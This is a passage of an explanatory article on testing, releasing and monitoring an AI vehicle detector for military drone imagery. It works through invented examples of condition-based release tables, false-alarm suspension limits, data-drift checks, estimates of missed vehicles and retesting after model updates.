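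Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that the Pentagon should accept more risk when it buys weapons so that troops face less risk when they fight. A counter-drone memo he signed in September 2026 applies the same reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and approvers should issue interim approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. The services must reuse each other's test results, and they may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version followed in November.

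The memo doesn't cover vehicle detectors, but similar rules could easily spread to them. Reusing test results would save a lot of time if two units fly the same camera over similar ground, but it would be a mistake if one unit tested in Arizona and the other flies over snow. A change of terrain should therefore count as a material change.

Rapid fielding may also conflict with independent testing in new organisations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan for an autonomous warfare command, with a new buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. A Senate proposal would give a similar robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Such a command would know what its operators need, but it would also be judging equipment it wanted to field.

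In an invented example, analysts working alone find 50% of vehicles in any weather. With the detector, they find 70% on clear days but only 30% on snowy days, when they spend their time on false alarms. If a fifth of days are snowy and vehicles are equally common on all days, analysts would find 62% of vehicles on average with the detector fielded everywhere, 66% with it fielded only for clear days, and 50% while waiting for a perfect model. Each side is therefore partly right, because both a delay and an unrestricted release would miss more vehicles than a release limited to clear days. False alarms could also endanger civilians, which the calculation doesn't include.

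### A release table

A release by condition needs pass marks that the tester fixed before the trial. Say the tester required 95% confidence limits of at least 70% for recall and at most 1 per square kilometre for false alarms. These results are invented, and all the passes are independent:

| Condition | Vehicles found | Lower limit for recall | False alarms in 100 km² | Upper limit per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
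| Bare ground, visibility over 5 km | 270 of 300 | 86% | 20 | 0.31 |
| Fresh snow, visibility over 5 km | 27 of 30 | 73% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Thaw, visibility over 5 km | 24 of 30 | 61% | 130 | 1.5 |
| Any ground, visibility under 1 km | 9 of 30 | 15% | 5 | 0.12 |

The detector produced the fewest false alarms in fog, but only because it reported so little there. In the thaw, it fails on both recall and false alarms. Its observed recall of 80% is above the required level, so more test passes might still show that recall is adequate, but they wouldn't reduce the rate of false alarms.

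The decision could then look like this:

| Condition | Status | Threshold | Who reviews alarms | What suspends use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground, over 5 km | Approved | 0.40 | One analyst | 35 rejected alarms in 100 km² |
| Fresh snow, over 5 km | Approved | 0.55 | Two analysts, separately | 60 rejected alarms in 100 km² |
| Thaw, over 5 km | Forbidden, except for collecting data | 0.60 | Test team only | – |
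| Under 1 km | Forbidden; log area as not searched | – | – | – |
| Anything not listed | Forbidden until tested | – | – | – |

The last row matters because people tend to treat an unlisted condition like the nearest approved one. Visibility between 1 and 5 km isn't in the table, so the detector isn't approved for use there, even though it would probably do fairly well at 4.9 km. The table should also name the exact model version, camera, flight heights and vehicle types, since the results hold only for those.

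The crew must be able to check whether the approved conditions are met. A visibility reading from an instrument in the valley is a much better limit than "light fog", which two operators will judge differently. The crew also has to change the detection threshold when the ground changes.

The suspension limits are high enough that chance alone should rarely trigger them. If the true rate over bare ground is still 20 false alarms per 100 square kilometres and alarms occur independently, the count would reach the limit of 35 in fewer than two searches out of 1,000. The limit of 60 over snow is about equally strict. In practice, false alarms cluster, so the unit should check where they came from before blaming the model. Analysts can also hide a problem by accepting false alarms, because the count includes only those they reject.

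The reviewers' role needs to be just as definite. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A trial in which analysts approve each alarm is weak evidence of how a system will perform when they only monitor it and can intervene. If the reviewers' role changes, the old release should lapse, even if the model stays the same.

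### Noticing unfamiliar images

Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can be fielded only if there is a way to detect changes in its environment, inputs and use. The department's manual also calls for timely detection of "data drift", a gradual or sudden change in the data the model receives. Software can detect drift by comparing each new image tile with the tiles from the trial.

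A simple version uses two features, brightness and edge strength. Suppose trial tiles have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and an average edge strength of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A foggy tile has a brightness of 140 and an edge strength of 5. It is 2 standard deviations from the first average and 2.5 from the second. If the features are unrelated, the squared distance is:

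D² = 2² + 2.5² = 10.25

If both features follow bell curves, only 1% of trial tiles would have a D² above 9.21, so the software flags this one. In practice, engineers use hundreds of features from inside the network and correct for correlations between them. The software should flag about 1% of tiles even on familiar ground, so if it flags 12% on one flight, the crew has probably left the tested conditions.

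This check can't detect a concept shift, such as a snow-covered truck that looks like a summer mound. An unusual tile, such as one showing a red tent, can also be harmless. The tester should therefore run the monitor during the trial and see whether the flagged tiles have lower recall or more false alarms than the rest, because a monitor that flags images at random would only add work.

### Looking for missed vehicles

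To find the detector's misses, someone has to search images in which it reported nothing. Random sampling works badly for this when targets are rare. In the earlier example, the detector in snow marked about 505 of 10,000 tiles and missed 5 of 10 vehicles. If an analyst searches 500 of the 9,495 unmarked tiles at random, there is a 76% chance that none of the missed vehicles is among them.

It helps to check more of the tiles that scored just below the threshold. An analyst could check the 500 highest-scoring unmarked tiles and a random one in 20 of the rest, which adds about 450. Each missed vehicle in the random group then counts as 20 in the estimate. If the analyst finds 3 vehicles in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimated number of misses is 23. That estimate is very rough because 20 of the 23 misses come from a single vehicle, so the unit would have to combine many flights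 to get a usable one. At 20 seconds a tile, the 950 tiles take more than five hours, so a unit might do this once a week. It should also mix in some images with known vehicles to measure how many the analyst misses.

A unit can test recall with less work by flying over its own trucks, because their position logs show where they were and no labelling is needed. But trucks parked on cleared ground at a base are easier to find than hidden ones, so a high score there means little. A falling score is more informative, because it suggests that the weather, the camera or the model has changed.

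### Retesting after an update

A new version should first run on the same stored images as the old one, with a separate result for each condition in the release table. Suppose the old version finds 85 of 100 vehicles in snow and the new one finds 88, including 8 that the old one missed, but misses 5 that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 58% of the time. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer the new version, and testers should check whether the 5 new misses are all the same type of vehicle.

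The stored set also needs many images of empty ground, because a score of 0.55 may not mean the same thing in the old and new versions. The tester has to reset the new version's threshold on these images before comparing recall and false alarms. Updates to the camera or file format also count as changes. Engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, and the manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression.

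Automatic retesting is becoming easier. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a 2026 instruction that connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver military software. These systems could test a detector on thousands of stored images overnight and catch failures before it reaches a unit. Repeated use would make those images a weaker test, but according to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, and images from each new season would be an obvious addition.

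Stored images are enough to test a small change to a model used in the same place. A new camera, an unfamiliar type of vehicle or a move to different terrain needs new flights, because the stored images don't show the change. If an update fails, the unit can return to the previous version, provided that someone kept it and its release table. If the problem is the thaw and the previous version never passed in the thaw either, the unit has to stop using the detector in those conditions and return to searching the images by hand.
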